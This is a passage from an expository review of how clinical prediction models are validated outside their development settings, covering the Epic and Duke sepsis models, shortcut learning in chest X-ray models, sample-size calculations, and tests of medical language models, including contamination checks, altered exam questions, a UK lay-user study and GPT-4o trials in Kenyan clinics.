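Once the data are comparable, a developer or hospital can test whether a finished model works on patients it has not seen. The result depends on which patients they choose, how many of them have the condition, and what they count as a correct prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) notes that published AUROCs for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model run from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Differences between hospitals and between the tests both contribute to that range.

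### Choosing the test patients

The easiest test is a random split. The developer trains the model on a random selection of patients and tests it on the rest. Duke University Hospital's team did this with Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis in emergency patients. As Valan, Prakash and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the team used 80% of the data for training, 10% for checks during development and 10% for the final test. A random split shows whether a model has just memorised its training patients, but not how it performs in a different setting, because both groups have the same doctors, machines and record-keeping habits. Splitting by image instead of by patient makes the test even easier, because X-rays of the same person can end up in both the training and test sets, a form of data leakage.

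Testing a model on patients from a later period at the same hospital captures some of the changes that occur over time. Sepsis Watch had an AUROC of 0.882 in Duke's internal test and 0.943 in the later period. AUROC depends partly on how varied the test patients are, and two groups from one hospital can differ enough to change it by several hundredths, so the higher figure does not mean that the model improved.

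A developer with data from several hospitals can train a model on all but one, test it on the hospital left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. The spread of the results gives some idea of what to expect at the next hospital. But one team has usually prepared all the data, and the hospitals may share a record system. In a fully external test, the patients come from a hospital that was not involved in development, and ideally a separate team runs the test.

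Most external tests use old records, which can be tidier than the data a model would receive on the ward. For example, a researcher might enter a blood result at the time the nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the model on live data, but clinicians do not see its output. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. From March to August 2024, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model scored every adult patient in the hospitals every 15 minutes. Because clinicians did not see the scores, the model could not influence the treatment that later determined who counted as having sepsis. For the same reason, a silent trial cannot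 show whether alerts would help patients.

Sometimes an outside hospital can't share patient records. *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance from limited statistical characteristics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025, npj Digital Medicine) tests a way to estimate a model's performance there using only summary statistics from the hospital, such as the average age of patients with and without the outcome. The method gives some of the developer's own patients more weight and others less until their averages match those of the outside hospital, then measures the model's performance on the reweighted patients. The study used five large American databases, treating each in turn as the developer's data and the others as outside hospitals. In 95% of cases, the estimated AUROC was within about 0.03 of the true one. The method could help a developer decide where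 a full test is worth the effort, but it can't replace one, because the summary statistics would not show, say, that a hospital's results reach the model late.

### How many patients a test needs

Researchers can measure how often a model misses a condition only in patients who have it, so the number of cases matters more than the total number of patients. For years, researchers followed a rule of thumb of including at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. If 2% of patients have the condition, finding 100 cases takes about 5,000 patients.

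Even then, the results are less precise than they look. If a model catches 60 of the 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision at hand, which the rule of thumb doesn't take into account. Riley and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed choosing the desired precision first, then calculating how many patients are needed to reach it. Their method calculates a sample size for each of several measures, including AUROC and calibration, and uses the largest. Dutta and colleagues used it to set the minimum size of their silent trial.

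The simplest calculation concerns the ratio of observed cases (O) to the number the model expected (E). A ratio of 1 means that the model predicted the right total. With n patients and prevalence p, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

SE = √[(1 − p) / (n × p)]

For 5,000 patients at 2% prevalence, this gives 0.099 and a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 1.21. A model that predicts the right total on average could therefore appear to be wrong by a fifth. Narrowing the interval to between roughly 0.9 and 1.1 requires a standard error of 0.051. Solving for n gives:

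n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²) = 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.051²) ≈ 18,800

That is about 377 cases, nearly four times the rule-of-thumb minimum. The original 5,000 patients would be enough to measure how well the model ranks patients (an AUROC of 0.80, to within about 0.04 in either direction), but far too few to check its probabilities.

### Shortcuts that a new hospital exposes

A large test set does not help if its patients share the training data's peculiarities. In the best-known early demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC fell from 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's network.

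Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed it, against 1.2% of the NIH's. Sorting the combined images by hospital alone would have reached an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network could also tell the two hospitals' images apart more than 99.9% of the time, so a model could use this difference. To test whether the imbalance affected the model's performance, Zech and colleagues drew new training samples from the two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better in tests at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

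The same problem was more extreme in COVID-19 research. Research teams in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so the source of an image predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on data of this kind. The models did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers found that the predictions were influenced by the lungs, but also by the letters that technicians place on the image to mark left and right, the edges of the picture and the position of the patient's shoulders.

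In both studies, the model would have passed a test on randomly held-out data, since the shortcut works equally well in the training and test sets. Testing at an external hospital revealed the shortcut because the link between an image's source and the disease no longer held there.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes the record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of a patient's data. The fitting method keeps the weights small to limit the effect of chance patterns. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

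In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

However, Epic and the University of Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Dutta and colleagues report that a later study, which also used diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83. Epic's figure was therefore reproducible, but it was based on a less useful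 definition of sepsis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of three eligible studies of the first sepsis model, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 hospital stays. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, but the sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. The model could therefore easily have performed worse than average at a given hospital. The evidence is also narrower than the number of sites suggests, because nine of them came from a single study and the other two were both Michigan.

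Developers' figures do sometimes hold up. Patel and colleagues pooled 15 results for Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will need intensive care or die. The pooled figure was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects some of the errors of those before it. Hospitals can fine-tune the model on data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

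*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters (visits from arrival to discharge) at four American health systems, just after each had fine-tuned the new model and switched to it. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the patients with sepsis.

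| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions (%) | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

The second row matters most to a hospital about to start using the model. Even after fine-tuning on local data, a score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and Michigan's threshold would have given Emory many more false alarms.

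AUROC was also a poor predictor of how often an alarm would be correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Wong and colleagues ran the original model in the background on the same patients, and the new model did better at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged were correct. This same-patient comparison is stronger evidence of progress than comparing Michigan's 0.82 with its earlier 0.63, because the two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently. However, it does not separate the effect of the new design from that of fine-tuning, since the original used the same fixed weights everywhere.

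In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues report on the new model running silently at three hospitals near Boston without local fine-tuning. Over 31,951 hospital stays, it reached an AUROC of 0.86, within the range seen at the fine-tuned sites. At a threshold of 25, it caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Performance evidently does not drop sharply without fine-tuning, but results from one hospital group are not enough to show that fine-tuning is unnecessary.

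### Why one model gets so many different scores

Some of the variation between hospitals comes from how sick their patients are. A change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC, but hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have more patients who are seriously ill for other reasons. In the data, these patients look much like sepsis patients. In the figures that Patel and colleagues collected, the first version's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did.

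The choice of test patients can produce a similar difference within one hospital network. In Dutta's silent trial, the AUROC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters. In two thirds of these, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 374 of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. Ranking such patients below someone with sepsis is fairly easy. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Differences in the patients tested probably explain part of the gap in the table between MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted less than about five hours, and Michigan, where the typical visit took most of a day.

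A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three definitions. Under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition and the one used in training, there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition used for American hospital quality reports, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under a third definition, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis across the population, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85. A buyer who compares two sepsis models by AUROC therefore needs to check that the tests used the same definition.

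Doctors' own decisions can also make a model look more useful than it is. The first version of Epic's sepsis model counted antibiotics among its inputs. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score rose, and this counted as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers excluded predictions made after treatment began. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's median warning time was zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments.

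The second version's performance falls less here. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop for Sepsis-3 when they cut off the predictions at the first culture or antibiotic order, but cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. This change in the patient group may explain part of the fall.

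A subtler problem is that doctors' decisions help define the outcome. Sepsis-3, as both teams applied it, counts only patients who had a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis went untreated therefore never appear as missed cases, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help a patient meet the definition, making the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk because clinicians at their four sites could see the alerts. They found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, describes a related feedback loop in which alerts lead to treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, and warns that later retraining must allow for it.

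The reported sensitivities leave out some missed cases. During a patient's first hour, the second version gives reliable scores only if a blood count is available. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model could not have given a usable warning for any of them, so counting them as missed lowers its sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. At Emory, which had the fewest exclusions, the same adjustment gives a sensitivity of 54%.

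The last choice is whether to count patients or predictions. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces hundreds of predictions in a long stay. Tuttle and colleagues first used the common method of taking one score per patient. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave the AUROC of 0.86. They then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%.

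The first method tends to produce higher scores for two reasons. It ignores early false alarms for patients who get sepsis days later. Patients without sepsis also usually leave sooner (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days), which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm. The second method is closer to what a nurse sees, although its results depend on the chosen time windows. Other teams found a smaller drop. Wong and colleagues pooled all predictions and got AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. One likely reason is that Tuttle's method compares only patients at the same point in their stay, so the model's result doesn't improve when it gives higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins.

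Even when sepsis had 12 hours to appear after a high score, staff at Wong's four sites would have had to check between 21 and 35 high scores to find one case. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to reduce this work. In Tuttle's data, silencing them for eight hours lowered the hour-by-hour AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one.

The choice of time window can distort a model's measured sensitivity. Ostermayer and colleagues reported that the first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within six hours of an alert and 41.5% over the whole hospital stay. For the lower figure, they moved 1,703 patients with sepsis into the group without it because their alerts and sepsis were more than six hours apart. Counting these patients as missed cases would have lowered the sensitivity to 10%.

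### A model that transferred well

Sepsis Watch kept its performance when tested in a distant health system. Duke trained the model, a recurrent neural network that reads a patient's measurements in sequence, on records from 2014 and 2015. The published version of the external test, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), covers 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four departments. All four values were higher than in Duke's internal test, for which the preprint gives 0.882 in one place and 0.83 in another, but only one was higher than the 0.943 from Duke's later period.

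With thresholds set at each department to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 16% to 24% of the alarms were correct. The correct alarms came on average three and a half to five hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The test involved a real change of setting, since two of the departments were not attached to a hospital and the test period included several waves of COVID-19.

Some features of the test made it easier, though. All the patients came through an emergency department, where the Epic model also does best. Valan and colleagues excluded anyone who had sepsis within an hour of arrival and looked only at the first 36 hours of each visit. They used a definition of sepsis developed earlier for the same project, and some of the people who tested the model had also built it. The results can't be compared directly with the Epic model's, so they don't show that Sepsis Watch is better.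 Valan and colleagues suggest that training on a varied population helped, as about 30% of the Duke patients were Black, but they did not train a second model on less varied data to test this.

### How much accuracy models lose in general

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed 171 studies of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. In familiar settings, the models were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. In unfamiliar settings, the models were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, but this second difference could be due to chance.

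The two figures come from different studies, with different models and diseases, so the gap of nearly nine points doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when it moves to a new setting. The statistical tests that Chen and colleagues report compare the models with the clinicians, not one setting with the other. The clinicians' steady accuracy makes it somewhat less likely that the unfamiliar studies simply had harder cases, but doesn't rule it out. Accuracy is also a crude measure, because a model that never flags the disease is right 98% of the time when 2% of patients have it.

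The definitions of the two settings also overlap. Chen and colleagues call a setting familiar if it is in the same country or city where the developers built the model, and unfamiliar if it is in a different country or city. A test in a second city of the same country fits both definitions. The search covered studies published between January 1998 and January 2024, so the review provides little evidence about current models. It also left out 339 studies of deployed models because they lacked details about patients or performance. The review supports the modest conclusion that an advantage over clinicians in familiar settings is weak evidence of an advantage elsewhere.

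### External validation or repeated local validation

Researchers disagree about how hospitals should use this evidence. The traditional view is that a model should pass an external validation before anyone relies on it. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue that such a test gives false reassurance, because a model that does well at one outside hospital may perform differently at the next, or after patients and equipment change. They propose that every hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterward, much as software companies keep testing a program after its release.

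The results for the second Epic model are the best argument for their view. Four external tests gave four different thresholds, and a fifth hospital could not have relied on their average to choose its own. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model locally. Repeated tests could also detect drift, which a single external study cannot.

Supporters of external validation can reply that a model may pass a local test for the wrong reasons. Zech's pneumonia model would have passed at both hospitals that supplied its training data, and would have kept passing until one of them changed its equipment or mix of patients. Repeated testing might then reveal the problem, but only after the model had made mistakes on real patients. An external test by an independent team can find such a weakness earlier, and every hospital considering buying the model can read the result. Hundreds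 of hospitals had already installed the first Epic model when the Michigan study appeared. Any of them could have tested it locally, but according to Wong and colleagues, health systems commonly introduce such tools without doing so.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model well. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta's trial together saw 102 sepsis cases in 11,215 encounters over five and a half months. To learn whether the model predicted the right number of cases to within 10%, they would need about 42,000 encounters, or nearly two years of combined data. If the hospitals were similar in size, each would need more than three years on its own, and by then the patients or the model might well have changed.

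The proposal to test locally and repeatedly is sound, but the case for replacing external validation is weak because the two tests serve different purposes. A hospital can use external validation to decide whether a model is worth trying, then run a silent trial on its own patients to set the threshold and estimate how many alarms its staff should expect. Hospitals too small to run an informative trial could pool their results with similar hospitals nearby, provided they also check each site separately for large differences.

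## Testing language models beyond examination questions

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a test of an LLM is truly external, because they do not know what was in its training text. Developers sometimes publish how much text they used, such as the 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that Sha and colleagues list for the Qwen3 models. But outsiders still cannot tell from this whether the text included a particular exam paper or hospital's guidelines.

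The same LLM may answer exam questions, check a prescription and advise a worried parent, and doing well at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will do well at the others. No single figure can therefore show whether an LLM's performance holds up at a new hospital, as AUROC can for a sepsis model. Researchers instead change the form of the question, the country, the date of the medical advice or the person using the model, and measure how much performance drops.

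### Questions the model may have seen

Many published scores come from public sets of exam questions. The most widely used, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions from the US medical licensing exam, and many websites carry copies. If the questions were in the training text, a model may simply be repeating memorized answers. Researchers call this contamination, the LLM equivalent of data leakage.

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on a family of small medical LLMs, reports an overlap of 1.10% overall, but 11.48% for one of its seven test sets. Removing the overlapping questions lowered the larger MedPsy model's average score only from 70.54% to 70.36%. On the set with the most overlap, its score fell by 1.1 points, while that of Google's MedGemma-1.5-4B fell by 2.9. The MedPsy team did not train Google's model, so the removed questions were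 probably either easier than the rest or also in Google's training data.

A search for overlap between test questions and training data can miss most of the text a model was trained on. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compared four test sets with its fine-tuning data and found at most 0.24% overlap. The check did not cover the much larger body of text on which the underlying model had already been trained.

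Researchers without access to a model's training data have to look for signs of memorization in its answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models only the answer options from 2,576 exam questions and asked them to write each question. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they were also accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct. Memorization of particular questions therefore seems to explain little of their scores. This evidence is indirect. A model that had never seen a question could infer its topic from a list of four gout drugs, and a model can fail to reproduce a question that was in its training data.

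### Changing the form of the question

Researchers can also alter a question so that remembering the usual answer no longer helps. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Aljohani, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier tests of this kind, a "None of the Above" test from 2023 and another set of altered MedQA questions from 2024.

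All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The two models that lost the least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should get the same score on both versions because the medicine has not changed, but the task has changed somewhat. A model can answer the original question by finding the best option on the list, whereas the altered one requires it to decide that every remaining option is wrong. This is harder when the question asks for the "most appropriate" next step and the second-best step is defensible. Doctors might lose marks for the same reason, but none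 took the test, so the results do not show how much of the drop is specific to LLMs.

Newer models also do much worse when the answer options are removed altogether. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. With the options, the best model scored 94.7% on MedQA, where the pass mark for humans is about 60%. When the models had to write their own answers, mean accuracy across all models and question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models, which Google specialised for medicine, had the largest drops.

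Part of that fall comes from the questions themselves. Without its answer options, a question like "Which of the following is the best treatment?" may have several good answers, but the judging model accepted only answers that matched the official one. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not first remove questions that depend on their options.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) filtered 38,431 questions from Polish medical exams, some of them in English versions, and altered 26,077. They made questions open-ended if they made sense without options. In some of the others, they replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". Where the original options were combinations, such as "statements 1 and 3 are true", the model had to list every true statement. After these changes, the best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost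 31 points on the Polish exams and 28.4 on the English ones.

These figures also overstate how much knowledge the models lack. A model that judges single statements correctly 90% of the time will get all of four independent statements right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the original format, it could often have found the right combination by being sure of just one or two statements.

Lasik and colleagues found little evidence of contamination. This finding and the reconstruction experiment suggest that the models benefited more from seeing the answer options than from having seen the questions during training. Clinicians are not given five possible diagnoses to choose from, so open-ended scores are a better guide to clinical use.

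They are also harder to mark. Lasik and colleagues had medical experts mark a sample of 743 answers that their judging model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had also marked. The experts accepted 220 and the model accepted 270. The experts objected to invented or misused medical terms, while the model relied more on whether the wording resembled the official answer.

### Other languages and health systems

LLMs do about as well on ordinary exams in some other languages as they do in English. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 editions of Japan's national medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, although all except Gemini did significantly worse on questions with images. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash on German Medical* questions,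 the three models answered 93% to 96% of 200 questions correctly, while medical students averaged 35% on the same test.

Japanese and German both have a large medical literature, so these results provide little evidence about languages with a smaller one. The Polish results can't isolate the effect of language because the English versions covered only the final exams for doctors and dentists, while the Polish set also included specialist exams for doctors, pharmacists and laboratory staff.

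Some mistakes in these studies are unrelated to language. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, one question describes a pregnant woman whose blood contains antibodies against the Rh factor, a protein on red blood cells. The antibodies endanger the fetus only if it has inherited the protein from its father. The woman had an affected child in her first marriage, which suggests that this pregnancy has a different father, so the right next step is to find out his blood group. GPT-4o instead recommended an ultrasound for fetal anaemia. The reviewers classed this as ignoring a statement in the question.

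A high score on a national exam also doesn't show that a model can direct a patient to the right services in that country. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) read a sample of conversations between LLMs and people in the UK. In one conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Even if the medical advice had been correct, the user could have been unable to reach an ambulance.

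### Advice that changed after training

Exam questions and their official answers become outdated. When Lasik's experts checked answers to the open-ended Polish questions, they discarded more than 150 items because the question was poor or out of date. A model that gives current advice on an outdated question is marked wrong.

A proper test of outdated knowledge must use questions whose correct answers changed on known dates and count how often a model gives the old answer. Vladika and colleagues came close to this and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

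*MedAgent-R1* reports a more encouraging result on 100 new questions that physicians wrote about guideline updates from 2025. The model answered 73.0% correctly, compared with an average of 75.12% on the usual benchmarks. The paper concludes that memorisation did not inflate the model's scores.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%, so the true gap could be more than ten points. The new questions may also have been easier or harder than the old ones. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that is unsure about a new recommendation from one that confidently gives the withdrawn one. The confident error is more dangerous because the old advice would look familiar to a doctor who had also missed the update.

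A hospital can give a model current guidelines to consult or let it search the web, but a model that searches the web during a test may find the test question and its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this problem on 6,803 medical questions from benchmarks released between 2020 and 2025. Newly written questions avoid the problem as long as nobody puts them online.

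### Members of the public as users

In all these tests, someone has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down clearly, which patients have to do for themselves. To see what difference this makes, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering.

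The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the models' success rates in per cent.

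| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

The participants did much worse than the models had done alone. In each LLM group, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the LLM groups' odds of naming one. Overall, participants chose the right care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

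Useful information got lost in both the participants' descriptions and the models' replies. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out facts the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

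Scores on the usual benchmarks would not have predicted how well users did. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Replacing the participants with a second LLM that played the patient did not predict their results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios that were difficult for them were not the ones that were difficult for real people.

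The participants were healthy people reading about an illness, so the study can't show what someone with real chest pain would do. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one may ask better follow-up questions, so the failure rates are a poor estimate for current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will benefit. A developer who claims that users benefit should test the model with real users, since neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how real users would do in this study.

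### An LLM assistant in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence of success in a new setting comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its record system. While the officer types, GPT-4o checks the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may ignore. Because the tool reads the notes automatically, the officer doesn't have to think of the right question, which removes one obstacle Bean's participants faced.

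*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

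The model needed considerable local preparation. Its instructions included Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserved a red warning. During the first month, Penda had to stop it from requesting tests that the clinics could not do. That month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could have been chance, and officers often left red warnings unresolved. The reduction reached 13% after managers began coaching staff and showing them how their response to warnings compared with their colleagues'. The study therefore tested GPT-4o together with a local prompt and a management campaign, and it can't show how the model would perform without them.

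Because Penda assigned clinicians at random within each clinic, differences between clinics are unlikely to explain the result. The measure of success is weaker because the physicians rated written records, and a tool that prompts an officer to write down a missing detail can improve the record without changing the care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, which is equally consistent with better records and better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and supplied several of the authors.

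A later trial at the same network measured patients' health directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and recorded how many had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

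After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results can differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. If treatment failed more often at such clinics, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

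The records improved again, and reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But the rate of correct antibiotic use did not change, and neither did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. This makes it more likely that some of the fall in errors in Korom's study reflected better notes.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so bad advice does not obviously explain the missing benefit. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and partly followed it in 57.3%, and the experts thought the officers' response was justified in 28.4%. As in Bean's experiment, much of the good advice was not used in the final decision. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the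 tool.

The trial's design also made a benefit hard to detect. Treatment failed for few patients, with or without the tool. The trial began four days after Korom's study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult, and a software fault briefly gave some of them access again. Some patients may still have benefited greatly. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Measuring how often this happens would take a much larger trial. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients.

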